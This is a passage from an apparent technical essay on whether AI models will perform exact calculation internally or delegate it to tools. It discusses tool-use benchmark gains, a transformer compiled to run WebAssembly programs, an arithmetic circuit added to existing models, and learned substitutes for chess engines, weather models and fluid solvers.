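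The solver condition has a different weakness, because the solver did the whole task. The prompt told the model to pass the starting row and the target row to a function called `solve`, which returned the answer. The model only had to copy the rows and report the result, and its remaining mistakes came from formatting and copying. The gap therefore measures the benefit of a program that already solves exactly this problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is an upper bound.

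Giving the model an ordinary interpreter would have been a fairer test, because the model would have had to write the program itself. Most current models could probably do that for these puzzles, since swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left always gives a shortest solution. The gap might therefore have stayed nearly as large. The choice of tool matters more for the paper's practical tasks. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score on finding software bugs rose from 24.1 to 86.4 per cent with a tool, but few programmers have an exact solver for that task.

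According to the paper's subtitle, delegation "becomes necessary", but the solver was more accurate at every depth, even for the shortest puzzles. The horizon therefore marks only where written reasoning becomes unreliable. One of the three authors, Jikun Wu, is affiliated with two AI companies that, according to the paper's disclosure, may have a commercial interest in systems that use tools. The companies did not fund the study or take part in it.

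### Is the gap shrinking?

If models are absorbing calculation, a tool should add less to each new generation. The labs publish some of the figures needed to check this, because they often test a new model on the same benchmark with and without tools. R&D World (2026) collected such scores in June 2026 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields:

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of missed questions recovered |
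|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Tools add fewer points for models that score higher without them, but those models also have fewer questions left to gain. The last column allows for this by dividing the gain by the share of questions the model missed without tools. By this measure, the first three models are about equal and only Mythos 5 stands out. Its score with tools is no higher than that of Mythos Preview, so the gap narrowed because the score without tools rose while the score with tools did not. If tools cannot help with the remaining questions, or the official key has wrong answers to them, the gap would narrow in this way even if models depended on tools as much as ever.

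The benchmark also provides little evidence about calculation, because a model with tools can gain a point by looking up an obscure fact as well as by running a simulation. In Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant that the model could search the web, read web pages and run code, and could work through up to three million tokens, according to a web page summarizing the test, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

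Cheng and colleagues' results are better suited to the question, although they compare a small and a larger model and not an older and a newer one. On AIME 2025, Python adds 17.5 points to TRICE-4B but only 10 to TRICE-30B, as though the larger model needed it less. But TRICE-30B already scores 99.2 per cent with Python, so its gain could hardly have been bigger. Measured by the share of missed problems that it recovers, Python helps the larger model more on all five tests:

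| Test | TRICE-4B | TRICE-30B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84% | 93% |
| HMMT 2025 | 54% | 59% |
| BeyondAIME | 31% | 40% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 20% | 29% |
| APEX 2025 | 9% | 17% |

So the same scores can show a shrinking gap or a growing benefit, depending on the measure used. Both measures are valid, but a gap in points must shrink as a test becomes too easy, and it can also be small when a test is too hard for either version. TRICE-30B solved none of the APEX problems without Python, so that test could not have shown any improvement in its unaided reasoning that fell short of a full solution.

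Researchers can make exact calculation problems as long as they like, so they can look for the length at which the model without the tool begins to fall behind. This is a better measure than comparing scores at one length. GPT-4o falls behind within the first 20 swaps. On addition, GPT-6.1 Sol falls behind somewhere between 100 and 300 digits, according to Mohsenvand's scores. A better model does as well without the tool as with it up to some length, but still falls behind on longer problems.

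## Running programs inside a transformer

A transformer can calculate exactly for far longer than GPT-6.1 Sol does if its weights are derived from a program instead of trained. Percepta demonstrated this in March 2026 in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, the article in which Tzamos makes his case for absorption. Percepta's blog, *Field Notes* (2026), describes the result as running arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

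The network is tiny, with seven layers that pass lists of 36 numbers between them, whereas large language models use lists of thousands. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that compilers can produce from C and C++. The network takes the program as input tokens, so it can run many different programs with the same weights.

### Adding 3 and 5

WebAssembly keeps its working values on a stack, a pile in which each instruction adds or removes values at the top. Tzamos shows a four-instruction program that adds 3 and 5. The network runs it by writing one line of trace per instruction:

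| Instruction | Effect | What the network writes |
|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 3` | Puts 3 on the stack | 3, and a mark that the stack grew by one |
| `i32.const 5` | Puts 5 on top of it | 5, and a mark that the stack grew by one |
| `i32.add` | Replaces the top two values with their sum | 8, and a mark that the stack shrank by one |
| `output` | Outputs the top value | 8, as output |

It then writes a token for "halt". Each number on the stack takes four tokens, one per byte, and the mark takes a fifth token. No instruction needs more than five tokens.

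The network can only add to its text, so it has nowhere to keep the stack itself. Tzamos compares the trace to a notebook in which nobody may change an earlier line. To do the addition, the network has to work out from the trace how high the stack is and which values are on top.

The network finds the height by adding up the marks. An attention head that gives every earlier token the same weight returns the average of their values. After two instructions the trace has ten tokens, two with the value +1 and eight with 0. The average is 0.2, and multiplying it by ten gives a height of 2. This means the values to add are in slots 1 and 2, so the network looks them up, adds them and writes 8. It tracks its position in the program with the same kind of running sum.

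### Looking up slot 3

Every entry in the trace has a key, a short list of numbers that works like an address label. To look up an entry, an attention head forms a query, multiplies it with each key number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each entry. In Percepta's network, the head returns the value of the entry with the highest score.

Percepta's keys have just two numbers. An entry for slot j has the key (2j, −j²), and a query for slot i is (i, 1). A query for slot 3 is therefore (3, 1):

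| Slot | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 30 − 25 = 5 |

Slot 3 has the highest score. In general, slot j's score is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)². This is highest when j = i, and every other slot scores at least 1 less.

In the 3 + 5 example, by the time the network outputs the result, the trace has two entries for slot 1, the original 3 and the sum 8. Their keys are identical, so they tie, and Tzamos's rule averages tied values, which would give 5.5. The network needs the latest value, 8. One way to get it is to add a small amount, which grows with every step, to the second number of each key. If this amount stays below 1, the latest entry for the right slot beats both the older entries for that slot and all entries for other slots. *Efficiently Representing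 Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), which proves that a transformer can run a computer's instructions one at a time in writing, also relies on finding the latest match.

Numerical precision also limits how many slots the scheme can use. The scores grow with the square of the slot number, while the gap between the top two stays at 1. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096², so beyond slot 4,096 the simple version of the scheme starts to retrieve neighbouring slots by mistake. With 64-bit numbers, this happens at about 95 million slots, or sooner if the keys also have to record which entry is newest. The "arbitrary programs" must therefore fit in a limited amount of memory, as on any real computer.

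### From a million comparisons to twenty

Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier entry. When the trace has a million entries, each head makes a million comparisons for each new token. Writing the whole million-token trace takes about 500 billion comparisons per head.

Percepta's keys allow a shortcut because, plotted as points, they lie on a parabola. Along the curve, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, like the 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 in the table. A search can compare two neighbours near the middle and discard the lower-scoring one and everything beyond it. In the table, comparing slots 2 and 3 eliminates slots 1 and 2, and comparing slots 3 and 4 eliminates slots 4 and 5, which leaves slot 3. Each comparison roughly halves the remaining entries, so searching a million entries takes about 20 comparisons.

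The method also works for two-number keys that don't lie on a parabola. The highest-scoring point is always on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points, and the corners of this outline have a natural order to search in. With one number per key, the highest-scoring entry would be the one with the largest or smallest key, so the network could not pick out an entry with a key in between. With three numbers the search still works, but Tzamos notes that it quickly becomes less efficient as the keys get longer.

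Keys in ordinary language models often have 64 or 128 numbers, so those models can't use the shortcut without changes. Their heads also blend the values of many entries, while each of Percepta's heads uses only the best match. Tzamos suggests that large models could use many more heads with two-number keys and blend only the few best matches. He says his team is still exploring how much this would limit a large model.

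The trace still has to hold every step, however fast the lookup is. The hard Sudoku takes about five million tokens, about 20 times a context window of 256,000. *Loom* (2026) avoids a growing trace by keeping the program and its data in a fixed-size grid that the network rewrites on each pass, much like the looped transformers of Giannou and colleagues. However, this leaves no written history of the calculation for a reader.

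### A rebuild in a day and a half

Percepta published its article without code or weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect with no background in machine-learning research asked an AI agent to test the claims using only the article. The agent wrote about 6,000 lines of Python in a day and a half on a machine without a graphics processor. The resulting network had 12 kinds of instruction and 964 compiled parameters. It computed Fibonacci numbers and multiplied by repeated addition, and its traces matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program.

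The agent chose the test programs itself, so this is weaker than an audit. But mistakes in a trace are easy to detect by comparing it with a real interpreter's, and the matches are good evidence that the design works. The rebuild also confirmed that lookup gets faster, by a factor of 35 with 50,000 entries. It showed that the time saved comes from the single peak in the scores, so "convex hull" is a slightly misleading explanation. Every point on a parabola is a corner of the hull, so the hull alone doesn't rule out any points.

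By 25 March Percepta had put its own code on GitHub under an open licence. The code can also compile a particular program directly into a network's weights, which the article had only proposed. A second article, "Constructing an LLM-Computer", followed, and PulseAugur lists it in *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*. An outside developer's partial port of the code, *mlx-transformer-vm*, shows that the original calculates its weights analytically, so it is misleading when Tzamos writes at one point that the model "learns" its interpreter.

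### Why not call Python?

Percepta's network generates 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and uses five tokens per instruction, so it runs 6,000 instructions a second. The same processor can run a few billion instructions a second directly, roughly 500,000 times as many. The network solves the hard Sudoku in about a million instructions, which takes just under three minutes. The processor can run a million instructions directly in less than a millisecond.

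Better engineering can narrow this difference. The rebuild, oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, now supports 55 instructions, and its repository lists speeds of 67 to 126 million steps a second for the fastest version. At 100 million steps a second, a three-gigahertz processor has only 30 clock cycles for each step. That is probably too few to run every full layer, so the fast version presumably keeps only the operations it needs. The more a programmer strips down the network this way, the closer it comes to an ordinary interpreter.

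One reply from defenders of the approach is that the model never has to stop and hand off control. If a tool call spends half a second starting the sandbox and restarting the model, Percepta's network can run 3,000 instructions in that time. It would finish short programs before the tool did, but fall further behind as programs got longer. Engineers can also make the hand-off faster, for example by keeping an interpreter running next to the model.

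So far Percepta has shown execution without a hand-off only in a network that does nothing except run programs. It has not shown a language model that reads a question in English, writes a program for it and runs the program in its own layers. Tzamos proposes several ways to achieve this, including pairing the fast network with a slower, more general model, but two separate networks would need a hand-off between them.

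Percepta has shown that the trace is readable, but this is a weak argument against using Python. Programmers can make a Python interpreter log each line it runs and the values of the variables, and they can leave the logging off when they don't need it.

Running a program inside the transformer could allow training through the computation, which Python can't offer. The rebuild's write-up gives this as the main reason to compile a program into weights, and Spivack makes a similar argument. Tzamos reports no experiment in which a model learned this way, and the design makes it difficult. When a head selects only the best match, a slight change to the query usually leaves the selection the same, so the error doesn't change and training gets no signal for adjusting the query. Choosing one token at a time causes the same problem. Blending the few best matches would help a little but would make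 the lookup inexact.

Even with that solved, it is unclear what a model would gain from training through a Sudoku solver that already works. It would be more useful for the model to learn what input to give the solver. Reinforcement learning can already teach that with an outside solver, though probably less efficiently.

### Compiled and learned execution

Tzamos guarantees that, within the limits of memory and precision, the transformer will run the compiled Sudoku solver correctly if the solver itself is correct. No trained model can match this guarantee. Mohsenvand's theorem calls for a guarantee of this kind, which follows from how the system is built rather than from tests.

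Before compiling the rebuild's weights, the agent spent five of its thirteen phases trying to train a network to execute programs. The trained network learned to fetch the right values from the stack, and with a curriculum of gradually harder programs it got 39 of 50 traces completely right. But it failed at integer addition. According to the write-up, it could learn when to add but not how. When the agent compiled the weights instead, everything worked at once.

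This one small experiment doesn't rule out training a transformer to be an exact interpreter. Other researchers have trained small transformers to add correctly, even in rare cases. The failure looks more like the one Bai and colleagues found in multiplication, where the same architecture failed or succeeded depending on how it was trained.

Meta used the learned approach on a much larger scale in its Code World Model, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, released in 2025. Meta trained it partly on records of Python programs running, which give the values of the variables after each line. The model learns to predict the next record, so it imitates an interpreter and can be wrong at any step. But it is more flexible than a compiled interpreter, because it can predict what a program would do even if the program is unfinished or calls a missing library, where a compiled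 interpreter would stop with an error. These predictions can help a model write and debug code, even if Python runs the code.

### A calculator in an existing model

Compiled circuits would matter more to whether advanced AI calculates internally if they worked inside general language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) built a circuit for exact addition, subtraction and multiplication into two such models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The circuit detects an arithmetic problem in the text and writes the digits of the answer, then the original model continues the sentence.

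On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite's accuracy rose from 15.7 to 97.1 per cent and Qwen's from 47.3 to 99.5 per cent. Briefly fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 arithmetic examples raised their accuracy to only 42.2 and 61.7 per cent. The models' scores on reading, reasoning and school mathematics hardly changed.

To make room for the circuit, Sah lengthened the lists of numbers that pass between the layers. In Granite, he added 1,140 numbers to the existing 2,560. When he instead cleared space within the original 2,560, Granite could still calculate but lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text. The circuit also slows the model down on text without arithmetic. Its most compact form raised the time Granite takes to read a 512-token prompt from 34 to 53 milliseconds.

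A model with an internal calculator can misuse a correct result, just as it can misreport what an outside tool returns. An earlier version of the Granite circuit wrote its answers one digit per token, whereas Granite normally processes digits in groups of up to three. With this circuit, the model's score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68 to 37 per cent. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong, but Granite misread the digits, for example as decimals.

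The six-digit circuit also handles only products of up to seven digits. The answer to 4,817 × 6,392 has eight, so the original model would have to work it out without the circuit. Sah's compiler can build larger circuits, but each has a fixed maximum size. Sah accepts that a model needs a written trace like Percepta's for a loop that may run any number of times. For comparison, Sah also tested an external Python program, which got all of the problems right without any change to the model.

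Others are trying to build more than a calculator into existing models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on the Qwenputer project, which is, by its own description, a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained language model.

Language models can now do some of this compiling themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested an MIT finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write a working neural network in a single reply, weight by weight and without tools. They asked it for networks of 20,486 weights that play the video game Breakout. In three attempts, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT researchers had reported that a network of the same design scored 25 after long training, though Goworek and colleagues suspect this baseline was weak.

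Astra appears to devise a strategy and translate it into weights. Goworek and colleagues had two models translate one of its networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they checked. The method worked much worse on handwritten digits, which no short list of rules can recognise reliably. Astra's networks identified 50 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network of the same design.

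Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested also scored higher when it wrote its strategy as Python code. This counts against the expectation that compiled weights will replace tools. Compiling works best for tasks that someone can already write as a program, and running that program directly is usually faster and easier.

### Knowing a tool and doing its work

Some research on "internalising" tools is easily confused with absorption. Two methods, TInR and ParaTool, store knowledge about tools in the model's weights, so the model no longer needs a description of each tool in its context. This saves many tokens when there are thousands of tools.

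Such a model might know without being told that a library has a function for solving linear equations and what arguments the function takes, but it still calls the function and waits for the result. Having this knowledge built in makes delegation more convenient and means it takes fewer resources, so if anything it supports the forecast that models will keep calling tools. Percepta and Sah are instead trying to have the network do the tool's calculation itself.

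### Is there still a ceiling?

Percepta's network keeps exact track of a program's stack, memory and position for about a million instructions while it solves the hard Sudoku. This conflicts with Guo and colleagues' claim that a transformer's architecture limits how long it can track a changing state. GPT-4o's accuracy on the sorting puzzles fell to 50 per cent after 22 swaps.

The conflict is greatest over network width. Guo and colleagues' square-root rule predicts only about two steps at Percepta's width of 36, scaling down from Llama-3.3-70B's 28 swaps at a width of 8,192. The rule may describe how some trained models behave, but it can't be a limit of the architecture.

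Guo and colleagues blame the growth in errors on thinly spread attention. Percepta's lookup heads can't spread their attention, because each selects a single entry, so Guo and colleagues could fairly reply that Percepta changed the architecture in the one respect that matters. But ordinary attention can come close to the same behaviour. It weights each entry by e raised to the power of its score. If the network multiplies the query by 20, the right slot's score is 20 higher than its neighbours' instead of 1 higher, and an entry in a neighbouring slot gets only e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of the right entry's weight. Even a million such entries would add up to only about 0.2 per cent of that weight. Telling a new entry from an old one in the same slot takes a much larger factor, because their scores are so close, and this requires more numerical precision. Sah's Granite circuit already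 runs on the model's ordinary attention, though only for short sums.

All of this is consistent with the theoretical limit on a single forward pass, because the trace carries each result to the next pass, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Percepta's contribution is to show that this can be fast enough to run real programs.

Guo and colleagues' measurements are still valid for the models they tested, but Percepta's network undermines their explanation, and with it the conclusion that exact calculations beyond a few dozen steps will always have to go to a tool. The network doesn't show whether training can make a large language model this reliable, because its weights came from a compiler.

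## Learned models that took over work from solvers

Percepta's network got its program from a compiler, but researchers in chess, weather forecasting and fluid dynamics have trained networks to do a solver's job. Some of these networks are good enough for daily use. They are the strongest precedent for AI absorbing the work of external tools, although they only approximate what the solvers compute.

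### Chess without search

A chess engine searches through sequences of moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a transformer can predict the result of this search without searching.

The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a move. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the best estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. Memorisation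 can't explain the results, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it managed only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games which programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A tournament between programs gives a cleaner comparison:

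| Player | Searches? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. By the standard rating formula, it would score about one point in every twelve games against that version.

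Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself with search. Its network without search is stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, so the transformer's rating is not the limit for play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network also plays at grandmaster level from a single forward pass. In the tournament, however, search added 440 points to Leela's rating.

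The transformer also had trouble finishing games it had already won. Its training data scored a forced mate in three and a forced mate in five the same, at 100 per cent, so it wasn't trained to prefer the faster one. It also had no record of its previous moves and could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues were demonstrating chess without search, but they solved this problem by handing some endings to Stockfish, which does search. When the network rated its five best moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation matched, the program played Stockfish's choice.

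Stockfish scores chess positions with a small neural network, trained on the estimates of an earlier version, and searches with ordinary code. In the strongest engines of 2024, networks had taken over scoring positions but not searching.

### Weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion in small time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run one of the best, the IFS. In February 2025, ECMWF put a learned model, the AIFS, into operation alongside it.

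*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. The network then uses its prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics model needs a supercomputer. Several days ahead, the AIFS is 12 to 24 hours better than the IFS, ECMWF's physics model, so its six-day forecast is about as accurate as an IFS forecast for five or five and a half days.

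In July 2025, ECMWF added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models, though at a lower resolution. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that the AIFS can also forecast ocean waves, with about 10 per cent less error than ECMWF's physics-based wave system.

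The single-forecast AIFS is weaker on heavy rain, partly because ECMWF trained it to minimise squared error, which rewards averages. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability, and miss the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 mm for each town, which is certain to be wrong. Moldovan and colleagues found that the AIFS predicts too few falls of more than 10 mm, and they attribute this to the smoothing and the model's coarser grid.

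The network also learns physics only from its training data. An earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and it predicted more rain from convection, or rising warm air, than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults with simple rules in the last layer, which set negative rain to zero and calculate convective rain as a fraction of the total. The rules also made the rain forecasts more accurate. However, nothing in the AIFS forces it to conserve mass or energy.

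### Heat without precedent

A network trained on past weather might fail when the weather breaks records. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three learned models underestimated the number and size of new records compared with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. They concluded that such models have a structural problem with unprecedented conditions.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that the comparison was unfair. Each of the three models is trained to give a single average forecast, like the 20 mm in both towns, and even a correct average falls short of extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the same three models and the physics model in the same way. The learned models' forecasts then contained more information about extremes than the physics model's in most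 settings.

Ensembles avoid the problem because they can give an extreme a realistic probability even when their average forecast is mild. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble from Google, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's misses to about the same level, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities.

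The size of this lead depends on which temperatures the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues' main results use ECMWF's own estimates of the weather. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the physics ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent of records and the learned ones 50 to 52 per cent. Against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, the physics ensemble was sometimes ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the learned models' advantage on heat grew as records were broken by larger margins, while their advantage on wind shrank.

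These results are good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast record heat. They cover one year, though, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics ensemble.

### What the physics model still supplies

The AIFS depends on physics-based systems for both its training data and its starting conditions. It learned mainly from ERA5, which ECMWF produced by running a physics model over past decades and correcting it with observations. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines new observations with a short physics forecast. According to ECMWF, the second version of the learned ensemble, from 2026, still starts from the IFS's initial conditions. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) states that the aim is "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths".

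This dependence may be temporary. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from measurements by satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other instruments. It builds its own starting state from the latest 30 hours of measurements and can issue a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving. It is still experimental and uses only some of the available observations.

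### Fluid equations and weak baselines

Weather models solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. Engineers solve similar equations for pipes, wings and engines. A solver runs faster on a coarser grid but is less accurate. A neural network trained on a solver's results can produce a new solution in one pass, and many papers have reported very large speed-ups.

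In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid-related equations. They counted a comparison as fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time and used a solver that was efficient for the problem. By these rules, 60 of the papers (79 per cent) used a weak baseline.

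The most cited paper reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than a solver that used a 64 × 64 grid. McGreivy and Hakim found that a better solver needed only a 7 × 7 grid, which left the network seven times faster. They repeated the comparisons from ten papers in the same way, and the solver did better in seven of them. Their review excluded weather, so their criticism doesn't apply to the AIFS.

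Later studies have made fairer comparisons, and learned solvers do better in some of them. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared neural networks with conventional solvers on flow through porous ground, a swirling two-dimensional fluid and the air pressure on a vehicle. They left out the computation needed for training, which favours the networks. The networks were faster on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the conventional solvers were faster at high accuracy. Adding training data or making the networks larger brought smaller and smaller improvements.

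The networks were faster for different reasons on different problems. For the porous ground, the speed came mainly from operations that modern hardware runs efficiently, not from doing less arithmetic. On the other two problems, the networks skipped work. For the swirling fluid, they replaced many small time steps with learned updates. For the vehicle, the network predicted only the pressure on the surface, while the solver had to work out the flow in the whole surrounding volume. Timings in *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) also suggest that networks help most when they can skip a lot of the solver's work. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the solver took 0.2 milliseconds per frame and the network took 7. On a fine three-dimensional grid, the solver needed 20 small steps per frame and took 44.5 milliseconds, while the network took about 15.

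When training counts as a cost, a network must also be used often enough to repay it. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity* (a different team from the one that studied weather records), calculate the number of solutions needed as

N = B ÷ (C_solver − C_network)

where B is the cost of producing the training data and training the network, and the other two terms are the costs per solution at equal accuracy. Suppose B is 1,000 seconds of computing, the solver takes 0.02 seconds and the network 0.01. The network then pays off after 100,000 solutions. If a harder problem takes the solver 2 seconds and the other figures stay the same, it pays off after about 500. The team found the same pattern in practice. Simple problems could require hundreds of thousands of solutions, and the number fell as problems got harder.

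### Good teachers and tolerant jobs

In all three fields, solvers produced much or all of the training data, and how a network depends on the solver affects how good it can get. The chess transformer copied Stockfish's estimates, so Ruoss and colleagues thought it unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. Ridham Patel (2026) showed in *The Symbol of the Surrogate* that networks for fluid equations can even learn the errors a solver makes by dividing space and time into steps. Standard tests don't reveal these errors because they treat the same solver's output as correct.

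The AIFS beat the IFS despite learning from physics-based data, probably because those data had already been corrected with observations. The network learned to predict the actual weather rather than the physics model's forecasts.

These jobs also tolerate approximate answers. A small version of the chess transformer chose Stockfish's top move in only 63 per cent of test positions, yet solved 83 per cent of its puzzles. A temperature forecast that is half a degree out is still useful. But a single wrong digit makes a product wrong, and Bai and colleagues' first network got most digits right but hardly any whole products. These successes are therefore weak evidence that training will let networks take over exact calculation.

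For many standard solvers, mathematicians can prove how the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. Huang and Stuart point out that no comparably sharp estimates exist for learned solvers. They recommend using standard solvers to check or replace the learned solvers' answers when accuracy matters.

### Is a learned specialist a tool?

The AIFS is a separate network that can't process questions in English. A language model that gets a forecast from it is delegating the calculation to an outside program, whereas Spivack and Tzamos expect execution to move inside the language model.

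People are already building AI agents that get forecasts from external tools. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a Python environment whose tools include weather forecasting and climate simulation. ECMWF is writing instructions that help general-purpose AI agents fetch its forecasts. To find out what agents struggle with, it asked one to plot the temperature over Italy for the next seven days, using data from several providers. The agent had to find the right service and write a valid request, but it didn't have to predict the weather itself. ECMWF's *From question to forecast* (2026) lists 27 obstacles, 19 of which concerned software and documentation.

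The precedent still weakens part of Brooker's case for delegating calculation to tools. He values tools partly because they give a model access to decades of work on algorithms, but in weather forecasting a network has now surpassed much of that work. And because a tool may itself be a learned model, a tool call no longer implies an exact calculation, or one whose steps a person could follow.

Weather data are also poorly suited to a language model. On the quarter-degree grid that Wessel and colleagues used, a single variable such as temperature takes 1,038,240 numbers, about four times the number of tokens in a 256,000-token context window. A general model could perhaps take in a more compact form of the data, as it does with images, but a specialized model already does the job in minutes.

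Chess is a small enough problem that a language model has done the solver's job itself. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on several board games that learned to predict the result and value of each move. In one version, a search program explored the moves and the model judged them, without any chess engine. In another, the model wrote out a search tree as text before choosing a move. With search, the model reached grandmaster level.

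The second version is full absorption, and it writes out its search where a person could read it. But it took special training on board games. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a general model without such training, was rated only 1755 against programs in Ruoss and colleagues' tests. Newer general models may well play better, but developers who want one to match specialists in many fields may have to train it for each field. A model that calls tools can use a new specialist as soon as someone releases it.

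## What deployed systems do and what each route costs

Coding agents call tools more than almost any other AI system. A coding agent is a language model that reads, changes and tests software, usually through a shell, the text window in which programmers type commands. A harness, the software around the model, runs each command and returns its output. In *What is Codemode* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on a harness named Pi, gives two reasons for relying on the shell. First, one command can feed its output into the next, so a model can combine programs freely. Second, models learn in training how commands change files, so they can save a file and then run later commands that read it.

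A shell gives the model access to most of the calculating programs on the machine. To add up the third column of a sales file with a million rows, an agent can write one line:

`awk -F, '{s += $3} END {print s}' sales.csv`

Most of an agent's tool calls are not for calculation, though. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts tools by whether they are used for perception, action or computation. Opening a file is perception and saving an edit is action. A model with perfect internal arithmetic would still need tools for both, so the number of calls an agent makes is weak evidence that models delegate calculation.

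### One script for a hundred issues

With ordinary tool calls, each result goes into the model's context before the model makes the next call. Codemode, whose name comes from Cloudflare, lets the model write a short JavaScript program that makes the calls. Pi runs this program inside the harness, in a sandbox without network or file access, so the program can reach the outside world only by calling tools. The program can pass one tool's result straight to the next without putting it in the model's context.

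In one of Ronacher's sessions, the agent was checking how users felt about Pi. Its script fetched 100 open issues from GitHub, where users report problems, and used a separate classifier model to label the mood of each. For each issue, the classifier received up to 4,000 characters of the issue itself and up to 800 from each of the last five comments, for a maximum of 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens. For 100 issues, that is up to 200,000 tokens, which would fill most of a 256,000-token context window, but none of that text had to enter the main model's context.

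Here the agent gave a language task to another neural network. In 2024, Wang and colleagues saw little point in this, because the second network would usually be weaker. In Codemode, the reason to do it is cost, since a weaker model that reads 100 issues cheaply can be good enough.

### Factoring a 270-digit number

The Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis reports in *RSA-896* (2026) that on 19 September 2026 he used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a well-known set of cryptography challenges. The number is the product of two 135-digit primes, and RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can find such factors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts this as the second record in 16 days and adds that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2048-bit keys in common use.

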